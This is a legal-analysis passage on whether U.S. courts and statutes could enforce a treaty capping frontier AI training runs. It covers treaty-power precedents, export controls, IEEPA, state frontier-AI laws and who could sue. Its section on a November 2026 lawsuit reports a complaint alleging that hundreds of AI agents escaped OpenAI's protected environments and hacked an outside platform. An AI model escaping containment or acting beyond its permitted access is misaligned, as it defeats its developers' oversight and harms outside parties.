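### *Missouri v. Holland*: can Congress carry out any valid treaty?

Every federal statute must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. In 1913 Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds, and two federal district courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, in which both countries promised to protect the birds and to take or propose the necessary measures. Congress passed a new statute in 1918. Missouri sued Ray Holland, a federal game warden, to stop him from enforcing it.

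The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the warden in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). The Constitution lets Congress make laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the federal government's powers, which include making treaties. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, the statute carrying it out was valid too, even if Congress could not have passed it without the treaty.

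Congress should be able to regulate industrial AI training under its power over interstate and foreign commerce, without relying on this ruling. Developers buy chips and sell access to their models across state and national borders. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the commerce power was broad enough to ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own medical use. A multibillion-dollar training run falls much more clearly within that power.

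Congress would still be wise to cite both powers, because the commerce power does not depend on any agreement. If a statute rested only on the treaty and the President later withdrew from it, a developer could argue that the statute no longer had a constitutional basis. *Holland* would also offer little support for a statute carrying out a political commitment, because the case concerned an Article II treaty.

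### *Bond v. United States*: how broadly will courts read the statute?

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and door handle. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the friend suffered only a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors still charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to argue that Congress had no power to punish such a local crime.

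In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Bond asked the Court to overrule *Holland*. Chief Justice Roberts and five other justices avoided the question by reading section 229 narrowly. States normally punish local assaults, so the Court required a "clear indication" that Congress meant the statute to cover them, and found none. Roberts also thought an ordinary speaker would not call Bond's chemicals a chemical weapon.

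The other three justices agreed that Bond should win but thought section 229 plainly covered her. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* notes that all three would have held that the treaty power did not allow the federal government to punish her. Justice Scalia argued that the Constitution lets Congress help the President *make* treaties, but that a treaty is already made by the time Congress carries it out. He warned that, on Holmes's view, the President and Senate could enlarge Congress's powers by signing a treaty on almost any subject.

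Scalia's reading of the clause is clever but too narrow. A government that could not carry out its promises would have trouble getting other countries to accept them, so the power to implement treaties helps the government make them. In any case, *Holland* is still the law. In *Bond*, the Court also did not decide whether the commerce power could have supported the prosecution.

Lower courts have read *Bond* as leaving some local offenders open to prosecution. In *United States v. Fries* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld the chemical weapons conviction of an Arizona man who had set off homemade chlorine devices outside a former customer's home, forcing neighbours to evacuate.

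A run on 100,000 chips is not a purely local crime, so a large developer would gain little from *Bond*. The decision could matter if Congress adopted the very low limits in the published drafts, under which 16 chips trigger regulation. A university student with a small cluster might argue that Congress meant to cover only industrial laboratories. Congress could prevent this argument by defining a training run precisely and expressly including academic and non-commercial runs. A numerical limit in the statute would also be strong evidence of what Congress meant to cover, and section 229 had nothing comparable.

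### The five models compared

| Model | Whom the duty binds | Do later treaty changes count? | Penalty | Who enforces | How a court becomes involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition on power (Article 21) | The President and military officials | Yes, as the Court applied it in *Hamdan* | None, but the commission loses its authority | The person on trial | The accused challenges the commission, for example by habeas corpus |
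| Ban by reference (Endangered Species Act § 9(c)) | Anyone subject to American jurisdiction | Yes, in practice, for the lists of species | Civil penalties, fines, up to a year in prison, forfeiture | Mainly federal wildlife officials and prosecutors | Prosecution, forfeiture case, or an importer's lawsuit over detained goods |
| Stricter rule governs (Clean Air Act § 614) | The EPA and the companies it regulates | Amendments in force and adjustments count, but other decisions of the parties do not | The Clean Air Act's ordinary penalties | Mainly the EPA and the Justice Department | Enforcement case, or a challenge to an EPA rule |
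| Displacement (Atomic Energy Act § 121) | The nuclear regulator, and indirectly its licence holders | Yes, for treaties and agreements that Congress approves | None, but the conflicting rule or action has no effect | Whoever the conflicting rule or action harms | Challenge to the regulator's action, or a defence against it |
| Restated offences (chemical weapons Act) | Any person in the United States, and Americans abroad | Mostly no, but the broad definition covers new chemical weapons | Prison up to life, or death if someone dies; civil penalties; forfeiture | The Justice, State and Commerce Departments | Prosecution, injunction, warrant application, or a company's compensation claim |

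## Whether any current statute could carry an AI treaty

Some other statute already in force might bring the model treaty into court, as the general phrase "law of war" in Article 21 did for the Geneva Conventions. The statute's wording would have to be broad enough to cover a treaty made later, and the statute would have to give a breach of the treaty some legal consequence.

### What Congress has and has not passed

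A statute on frontier AI would be the natural place for such wording, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that a federal standard could follow from the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January.

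Federal law has not displaced the states' AI laws either. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026), an executive order from President Trump directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the department would have to win in court or Congress would have to override the law by statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws for three years, but Congress has not enacted it.

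That leaves older federal statutes, which Congress wrote for other purposes, and the new state laws. Four of the federal statutes give the President powers that might cover part of an AI treaty.

| Statute | What the President can control | Clauses it could support | Is treaty compliance a condition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Exports, and Americans' help with certain weapons and foreign security services | B, for American chips abroad; a little of C | No, though one paragraph comes close |
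| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Property and transactions with a foreign interest, during a declared emergency | A, B and D, if a foreign interest exists; part of E | No |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Information from industry, and some supplies for national defence | C, but only for American officials | No |
| UN Participation Act, section 5 (1945) | Economic relations with foreign countries | None, unless the Security Council adopts the treaty's limits | Only as a ceiling on what the President may do |

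### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act has the wording closest to Article 21. Its statement of policy lists fulfilling the country's "declared international obligations" among the reasons for restricting exports. Another listed purpose is to carry out "obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements". The statement's final paragraph allows officials to use the Act's powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it.

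Suppose an AI treaty also barred each country from selling advanced chips to countries outside it, and the Commerce Department then licensed such a sale. A rival chipmaker could argue that the department had acted against one of the Act's objectives and so had no power to grant the licence. Hamdan made essentially the same argument about Article 21.

The chipmaker would probably lose. The Act's objectives also include using controls only as far as necessary and keeping American companies competitive abroad. No licensing decision can fully serve all these aims, so a judge would probably read the final paragraph as an instruction to weigh them. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so the chipmaker would have trouble getting a court to hear its argument.

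The word "all" could even help opponents of a treaty. The Act requires the President to maintain American leadership in technology when he uses his powers under it. If the Commerce Department restricted a company's exports to carry out a cap on training, the company could argue that slowing American developers does not further that objective.

The larger problem is that the Act covers exports, and a company that trains a model on its own chips in Virginia exports nothing. The U.S. Code also lets the President control what Americans do anywhere in the world, but only in relation to six subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. An American company could therefore need a licence to train a model for a foreign intelligence service,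 but it would not need one to train the same model for the public.

A government lawyer might argue that the weapons categories cover ordinary training. The U.S. Code's *Additional authorities* requires Americans to get a licence for activities that "may support the design, development, production" or use of the listed weapons. A model that is good at biology could help someone design a biological weapon, so training it arguably "may support" that design. But the President's underlying power concerns activities relating to "specific" weapons, and a general-purpose model does not relate to any particular weapon. Even if a court accepted the argument, the licence requirement would depend on what a model could do rather than on the treaty's threshold.

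The Act would be much more useful outside the United States, because the Commerce Department can attach conditions to export licences. The department could allow a company to ship 100,000 chips to a data centre in the Persian Gulf only if nobody used them for a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who wilfully broke that condition could face criminal charges, so clause B would have real force over American chips abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule restricted where a company could send a model, but did not stop anyone from training one. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

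The Act offers slight support for clause C. It lets officials demand information and inspect "items, in any form, that are subject to controls". The government could argue that advanced chips in an American data centre are such items, and send Commerce Department staff to count them. It would have a harder time justifying letting foreign inspectors in to see how a developer uses the chips, since that use has little to do with exports.

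### Emergency powers and the tariff decision

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is broader, but it requires a foreign connection. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the country. He may then, among other things, regulate or prohibit the use of "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

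A training run that an American company funds itself and carries out on its own chips would fall outside this wording. But many frontier developers have foreign investors, lenders and customers, and courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), the D.C. Circuit let the Treasury freeze the assets of a Texas charity linked to Hamas without proof that Hamas had a legally enforceable claim to them. So if a foreign company owned the chips and leased them to the developer, the government would have a serious argument that it could prohibit their use for a run above the threshold. The argument would be weaker if the only foreigner involved was a shareholder, because a shareholder owns part of the company but not its chips.

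In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Small businesses and twelve states sued. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act's power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to tax it.

A training cap is not a tax, so this holding does not rule out a cap under IEEPA. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Act's verbs authorise steps such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. An order prohibiting the use of foreign-owned chips for large training runs would fit that description much better than the tariffs did.

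Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that is riskier for a President. In it he relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise a power of great economic and political significance. He noted, as evidence against the power, that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in nearly fifty years. A developer could likewise argue that no President has used IEEPA to limit how much American companies may compute at home.

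Roberts rejected the government's arguments that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes or foreign affairs. But his reasoning on foreign affairs depended on the Constitution giving the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. A President carrying out a security agreement with China could claim some constitutional authority of his own, and the developer would reply that regulating domestic business is also Congress's job.

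How much the doctrine would matter is uncertain, because only three justices used it against the tariffs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough, and the three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs. A majority might therefore decide a case about a training cap mainly on whether the training run involved foreign property.

A legally doubtful cap could also stay in force for months before the courts struck it down. The trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the lower courts paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision almost nine months later. Developers could complete or abandon several training runs in that time.

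#### Is a model "information"?

IEEPA has another limit that could matter for AI. It protects the import and export of "information or informational materials", including films, photographs and CD-ROMs, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempts to ban TikTok.

A trained model is a file of numbers, and a developer could argue that the file falls under IEEPA's exception for informational materials. If a court agreed, the President could not use IEEPA to stop the developer from sending a finished model abroad and would have to rely on export controls. The exception does not protect certain items that export controls already cover.

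The exception would not protect the training run itself. It applies to imports and exports, and the Treasury has long interpreted it to cover only materials that already exist, which a model in training does not. A developer might have a stronger argument that it was importing its training data.

#### What IEEPA would add to the treaty

Within its limits, IEEPA would let a President prohibit the training runs covered by clauses A and B without an implementing statute. If the treaty council lowered the threshold, he could amend his order to match, and a court could apply the amended order without having to treat the council's decision as law. Wilfully violating such an order is already a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, which would provide some of the penalties clause E requires.

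But IEEPA permits the President to act and doesn't require him to, so he would not violate it by ignoring the treaty. The Court observed in *Learning Resources* that the tariffs applied regardless of existing trade agreements, yet the importers won because Trump had exceeded the statute, not because he had broken those agreements. A later President could also end the treaty's domestic enforcement by ending the emergency.

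### Defence surveys

The Defense Production Act would help the government find out about training runs. Section 705 lets the President inspect companies' premises and records, take sworn testimony, and require companies to provide reports. One stated purpose of these powers is to study whether American industry can support the national defence.

In October 2023 President Biden used the Act in an executive order on AI. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, who held the resulting weights, and how the models had performed in safety tests. The model treaty uses the same threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but never finalised it, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

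Another President could issue a similar order to help carry out clause C. American officials could then collect a developer's training logs and perhaps inspect its data centre, subject to the Fourth Amendment. Section 705 gives no powers to international inspectors. It also protects information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. The President would have to make that finding before giving the logs to a treaty body.

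Critics of the 2023 order objected that Congress had meant these surveys for the defence industry, not for permanent supervision of a commercial product. Their objection was reasonable, although a government worried about AI-designed weapons could plausibly connect frontier models to national defence. The penalty is also small for a company, which faces a fine of at most $10,000 if it wilfully refuses to answer, though an individual could go to prison for up to a year. Most of the Act, including section 705, is temporary. In 2018 Congress extended these provisions only to 30 September 2025, so any use after that date depends on a further extension.

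Another part of the Act lets the President allocate materials and facilities to promote the national defence. In theory he could ration chips so that no developer had enough for a run above the threshold. But Congress allowed him to control a material in the civilian market only if it is scarce and essential to defence, and if he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. Congress also designed this power to get supplies to the military, whereas a training cap would leave some chips idle. Neither part of the Act makes anything depend on a treaty.

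### Security Council measures

Congress has been willing to give domestic effect to international decisions in advance, as it did in section 5 of the UN Participation Act. When the UN Security Council orders economic measures under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the President may regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications with foreign countries "to the extent necessary to apply such measures". President Johnson used this power to carry out the embargo on Rhodesia. Congress partly overrode the embargo in 1971.

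Section 5 would not cover decisions of the council in clause D, because that council is not the Security Council. For section 5 to apply, the United States and China would have to persuade the Security Council to adopt the treaty's limits as an Article 41 measure. That would be possible if they had already agreed on the limits, but Britain, France or Russia could veto the measure. If the Security Council adopted it, the President could stop American companies from selling chips or computing time to a country that ignored the limits. Section 5 still would not cover the run in Virginia, because that run is not an economic relationship with a foreign country.

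Section 5 resembles Article 21 in that an international rule limits the President's power. If the Security Council banned sales of AI chips and the President used section 5 to ban sales of laptops, a laptop maker could argue that he had exceeded what the measure required. A court would have to interpret the resolution to decide the case. But this would only restrain a President who did too much. Section 5 provides that the President "may" act, so he could ignore the Security Council without breaking this statute.

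### California and New York

California was the first state to pass a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A run at twice the model treaty's threshold would therefore come under SB 53, but the statute would not stop it, because it mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

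California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" several subjects, including incorporating "international standards". No court has decided whether this phrase includes a treaty, so what follows is inference from the wording.

The phrase probably does not incorporate the model treaty's terms. "Standards" beside "industry-consensus best practices" most naturally means technical guidance, such as that of the International Organization for Standardization. Even if the word covers treaties, the developer only has to describe its approach. A company could satisfy the requirement by writing that it had considered the treaty's threshold and decided not to follow it.

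The result would be different if the company promised in its framework to stay below the treaty's threshold. The California Code's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a developer that breaks its own framework. The state's Attorney General could sue, and a California judge might have to interpret the treaty to decide whether a run had exceeded the limit. The treaty's limit would apply only because the company had adopted it, and the law allows the company to modify its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

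The treaty might also affect which developers SB 53 covers. From January 2027, section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, taking account of thresholds in international standards and federal law. If clause B were self-executing, its threshold would be part of federal law, so the department would have to consider it. But the recommendations go to the legislature, which can ignore them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, criticises this arrangement because the law cannot keep itself up to date. The group wants a federal law to let agencies set and enforce standards for companies.

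The same group praised New York's RAISE Act because the bill would have stopped companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the bill's text with disclosure rules much like California's. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

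The RAISE Act has slightly firmer wording on international standards, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating them. Its penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But here too, a developer could apparently comply by describing in detail why it does not follow a treaty.

Another provision of the RAISE Act is closer to the incorporating statutes that Congress has passed. Developers must report serious safety incidents to a new state office, normally within 72 hours. The office may designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer may then choose to follow the federal rules instead. If that developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates New York law.

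Suppose an AI treaty were self-executing and required developers to report incidents. The office could arguably designate the treaty as a federal law, and New York's Attorney General could then seek penalties from a developer that had chosen to follow the treaty but failed to report an incident. This is also an inference, and it would not help enforce the model treaty, because none of its five clauses covers incident reports.

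A state could go further and write the treaty's training cap into its own law. A state court would then apply that law without deciding whether the treaty was self-executing. A developer charged with breaking the cap would probably argue that the state was interfering with foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law penalising companies that did business with Burma, because Congress had put the President in charge of sanctions on that country. A state law that exactly matched a ratified treaty would be easier to defend, unless the President or Congress had decided not to enforce the treaty domestically.

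### Where the comparison with *Hamdan* fails

No current statute makes a power over AI training conditional on complying with a treaty, the way Article 21 did for military commissions. In *Al-Bihani*, two judges refused to read such a condition into a general grant of power. A court would have even less reason to read a condition about an AI treaty into an old statute that doesn't state one.

The private party's role is also reversed. Hamdan was challenging the government's actions, whereas a developer that exceeds a training cap is not using any government authority that a court could invalidate.

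*Hamdan* might be more useful to the developer. If a President used IEEPA to cap training, a developer with no foreign investors, lenders or customers could challenge the order. It would argue, as Hamdan did, that the President had exceeded limits set by Congress. It could also cite the importers' successful challenge to the tariffs.

Courts already knew the law of war when Congress referred to it. The Union army had issued a written code in 1863, diplomats had codified much of the law at The Hague in 1899 and 1907, and military tribunals had applied it for generations. Countries have no established practice on limiting AI training, so a judge interpreting a statute's general reference to international law would have little to rely on except the treaty's own text.

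This difference matters less if the treaty is precise, because a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves less room for argument than the words "regularly constituted". But a judge would still have no earlier decisions on how to count connected training runs.

Finally, the government in *Hamdan* did not dispute that the Geneva Conventions were part of the law of war. A developer being sued would dispute every step of the argument, and the government's concessions would not bind it. Justice Kennedy's view that the Conventions were part of the law of war also had support from the War Crimes Act, but Congress has passed no similar statute recognising a rule on AI training.

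### When a general phrase could work

The strongest reply is that "law of war" did not look promising before *Hamdan* either. "International obligations" would be a better phrase because it plainly includes treaties, and the country's obligations change whenever it joins a new one. If Congress used the phrase in an AI statute in 2027 and the United States ratified an AI treaty in 2030, a court following *Hamdan* would have good reason to read the phrase to include the treaty.

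Federal aviation law already contains a phrase of this kind. It requires the Secretary of Transportation to act "consistently with obligations of the United States Government under an international agreement". In *Air Line Pilots Association v. Chao* (2018), four unions argued that a statute and an aviation agreement with the European Union required the department to refuse a permit to an Irish subsidiary of the airline Norwegian. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the unions after interpreting the agreement and finding that it did not require a refusal.

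This can work in aviation because a foreign airline needs a permit to fly to the United States. Suppose Congress required a licence from the Energy Department for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and told the department to act consistently with the country's international obligations. If the department licensed a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP after the United States had joined the model treaty, a court could hold that the department had exceeded its authority and cancel the licence. The company could not lawfully carry out the run without a licence, so limiting what the department may license would also limit what the company may train.

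Clause A would then be the most useful part of the treaty, even though a court would probably not enforce the clause by itself against a developer. "No Party shall permit a training run above the threshold" binds the United States, and a licence is a form of permission. As in *Hamdan*, the court would not have to decide whether the treaty was enforceable without the statute.

The comparison with *Hamdan* is equally close when the government trains a model itself. If Congress funded a supercomputer at a national laboratory on condition that the Energy Department comply with international obligations when using it, a training run above the threshold would be an official act outside the department's authority, much like Hamdan's commission. Clause D would still be a problem, because after *NRDC* a court might refuse to treat a number the council chose later as one of those obligations.

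For private developers, the comparison depends on whether they need a licence. As of December 2026, an American company does not need a federal licence to train a model of any size in the United States.

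## Who could sue, and what an implementing statute would have to say

If the United States ratified the model treaty and Congress did nothing more, anyone who wanted to stop a training run above the threshold would have to sue on the treaty itself. The treaty would have to be self-executing. The plaintiff would also need standing and a legal claim against that particular defendant, which the federal government can establish fairly easily but most private plaintiffs cannot.

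### The United States sues a company

The government's best precedent is its suit against the Sanitary District of Chicago, a public corporation of Illinois. Chicago had reversed the flow of its river so that the city's waste drained towards the Mississippi, and the District flushed the channel with water from Lake Michigan. The Secretary of War had allowed it to take 250,000 cubic feet a minute. The government alleged that it was taking at least 400,000 and lowering the level of the Great Lakes.

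In *Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an injunction that kept the district from exceeding its limit on water drawn from Lake Michigan. Justice Holmes wrote that the United States could sue partly "to carry out treaty obligations to a foreign power", referring to a 1909 treaty with Britain on waters shared with Canada. He added that the Attorney General needed no statute to bring the suit. The injunction limited the flow of water without closing the channel, so it also resembled the order the government would want against an AI developer.

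But Holmes relied mainly on federal power over commerce, with the treaty as a secondary ground, and in 1899 Congress had prohibited unauthorised changes to navigable waters. So the case is good authority that the government may sue to protect a treaty, but it gives less support to the idea that a treaty alone gives the judge a rule to apply. The same is true of a more recent water dispute. In its *Texas v. New Mexico* (2017) brief, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that it could seek relief against New Mexico to protect a treaty duty to deliver water to Mexico. In 2018 the Supreme Court let the United States pursue its claims, but those claims rested on an agreement between states that Congress had approved.

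Without an implementing statute, even the federal government may be unable to enforce a treaty in court. In July 2023 Texas put a 1,000-foot line of buoys in the Rio Grande to deter people from crossing. The United States sued under the 1899 statute and later added a claim under the 1848 Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo. In that treaty, the United States and Mexico each promised not to obstruct navigation on the river without the other's consent. In *United States v. Abbott* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas let the statutory claim proceed but dismissed the treaty claim. Judge David Ezra held that the promise was not self-executing and that courts could not enforce it, "even in suits by the United States". He noted that the government had never brought such a claim in the treaty's 175 years and that the article specified no remedy.

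A developer would cite this ruling, though it does not bind other judges. Clause B is easier to enforce than the 1848 promise because it is addressed to persons and contains a number. It also does not specify a remedy, but that seems a weak objection, because when a treaty forbids an act, the obvious remedy is an order not to commit it.

The government's suit therefore depends on whether clause B is self-executing. If it is, the Attorney General can sue and a judge can order the company to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. If it is not, the court will grant the company's motion to dismiss.

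The government would also need to win quickly. The Chicago suit began in 1913, and the first judge held the case for about six years before ruling. A preliminary injunction is faster but more vulnerable to reversal. Judge Ezra granted one against the buoys under the 1899 statute, and the full Fifth Circuit reversed it in 2024, partly because of gaps in the government's evidence.

### A nonprofit or a competitor sues a company

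If the Attorney General does nothing, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk might sue the developer in federal court. It would first have to show standing, which means a concrete injury of its own that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. A danger that threatens everyone equally is hard to present as such an injury. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors and medical groups lacked standing to challenge looser federal rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, and the groups could not create an injury by spending money to oppose the rules.

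A competitor that obeyed the cap and lost customers to the company that broke it would have a stronger claim to standing, because lost money is an ordinary injury.

Both plaintiffs would then need a right of action, and the competitor would probably fail on that requirement too. Clause B forbids conduct without giving anyone a claim, and lower courts since *Medellín* have presumed that treaties do not let private parties sue. The Supremacy Clause does not create a right of action either. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center, Inc.* (2015), companies that provided in-home care in Idaho sued state officials for paying them less than the federal Medicaid statute required. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. Justice Scalia wrote that the clause makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law but is "silent regarding who may enforce federal laws in court". The clause covers treaties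 in the same sentence as statutes, so his reasoning should apply to both.

*Armstrong* does recognise an old judge-made remedy that lets people ask a court to stop officials from acting unlawfully. An AI developer is not an official, so the remedy does not help the nonprofit or the competitor.

State law offers a way around these obstacles. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and the state's courts let plaintiffs use it to sue over violations of other laws, including federal ones. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to sue under it over violations of a federal statute on savings accounts, even though Congress had repealed the provision that let them sue under the federal statute itself. If clause B were self-executing, a nonprofit could argue that exceeding the threshold was an unlawful business practice.

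Federal standing rules do not bind state courts. California requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but in 2023 its Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could meet this requirement by diverting staff time to oppose an insurer's policy.

This is probably the most promising route for a private plaintiff under the model treaty. The developer would reply that a state cannot let private parties enforce a treaty that the President has chosen not to enforce, and *Garamendi* would give that reply substantial support.

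#### The November 2026 lawsuit

Nonprofits are already using this California law against AI developers, without a treaty. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in state court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

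Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the four groups filed together, relies heavily on warnings from the companies' own executives. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacked an outside platform, and it argues that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response.

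None of the five practices involves a numerical limit, so a judge would have to decide, for example, what counts as developing superintelligence. If clause B were self-executing, the plaintiffs could add a claim that depended on counting operations.

State officials have also sued. Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that the motion was still pending in November, and that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. A lawsuit can apparently affect training before a judge rules.

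### A citizen sues an agency

A citizen might instead sue the government for ignoring the treaty. The usual basis is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people harmed by a federal agency's final action ask a court to set it aside.

If the agency has done nothing about a developer's training run, the suit will fail. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The citizen's position is even worse under the model treaty, because no agency has the job of enforcing it.

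The citizen would have a better defendant to sue if the government took part in the training run, as in the earlier example of the Energy Department's supercomputer. A rival developer that had lost the contract would have standing to challenge the department's agreement, but a worried citizen probably would not.

If the President approves the run personally, the APA does not apply, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* explains that plaintiffs can still use the older judge-made remedy, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*. The court would normally direct its order at the officials who carry out the President's decision.

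This remedy is very narrow against agencies. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the state and Fasken, a local ranching and oil business, argued that the commission had no power to grant a license it had given a company to store nuclear waste in west Texas. They could not sue under the ordinary review statute because they were not parties to the licensing proceeding, but they argued that courts could always review action beyond an agency's authority. The Supreme Court disagreed 6–3. Justice Kavanaugh quoted a lower court's comparison of such claims to a Hail Mary pass, and wrote that this review is available only when an agency acts "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute.

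The citizen could make a respectable argument that a self-executing clause A ranks equally with a statute and is a specific prohibition, though the Court mentioned only statutes in its test. According to Lawfare, courts have been more willing to review the President's own actions, and the 2025 decision should not change that.

The government would also invoke the political question doctrine, under which courts decline to decide disputes that the Constitution leaves to the other branches or that judges have no standards for deciding. The Marshall Islands sued the United States for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case in 2017, partly because a promise to negotiate gave judges no clear standard to apply.

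A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is much more definite. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), conservation groups sued to force the Secretary of Commerce to certify that Japan was undermining international whaling limits, which would have triggered sanctions. The Supreme Court held that the political question doctrine doesn't bar judges from interpreting treaties and statutes just because a case affects foreign relations. But it ruled against the groups 5–4 because the statute left the Secretary a choice. A suit over clause A could fail for the same reason if a court thought the treaty let the government decide how to comply.

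### A company resists an order

A company that receives a government order has the strongest position of the four. Suppose the Commerce Department orders a developer to abandon a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cites only clause A. The developer plainly has standing and can challenge the order under the APA. If clause A is not self-executing, the department has no authority for its order and the developer should win, for the same reason President Bush's memorandum failed in *Medellín*.

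The closest parallel to *Hamdan* is a case where the order goes further than the treaty. Suppose clause B is self-executing, the council lowers the threshold to 4 × 10²⁵, and the department then orders the developer to stop a run of 8 × 10²⁵. The developer can argue that the treaty is the government's only source of authority, and that the ratified text restricts only runs above 10²⁶. Like Hamdan, the developer would be using international law to show the limits of a power the government claims.

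*United States v. Rauscher* (1886) supports this kind of defence. Britain extradited William Rauscher, an officer on an American ship, on a charge of murdering a crew member. Prosecutors then won a conviction for a lesser offence, inflicting cruel punishment on the same man. The Supreme Court held that the United States had obtained Rauscher under a treaty and so could try him only for the offence named in the extradition. Rauscher did not need a right to sue, because the government had brought him to court.

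A treaty can also provide a defence in a private dispute. Suppose a cloud company refuses to supply computing power for a run above the threshold, and the developer sues for breach of contract. If clause B is self-executing, the cloud company can argue that the contract required something illegal. As Scalia wrote in *Armstrong*, judges are bound by federal law once a case is properly before them.

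### How much the *Charming Betsy* canon adds

Any of these litigants might also ask the court to interpret an existing statute in the treaty's favour, citing the 1804 case of the schooner *Charming Betsy*. The US Navy seized the ship in 1800, during a naval conflict with France, under a statute that barred Americans from trading with French territory. Its owner was born in Connecticut but had become a Danish subject. Chief Justice Marshall ruled for him, reasoning that courts should not read a statute to violate the law of nations if any other reading is possible.

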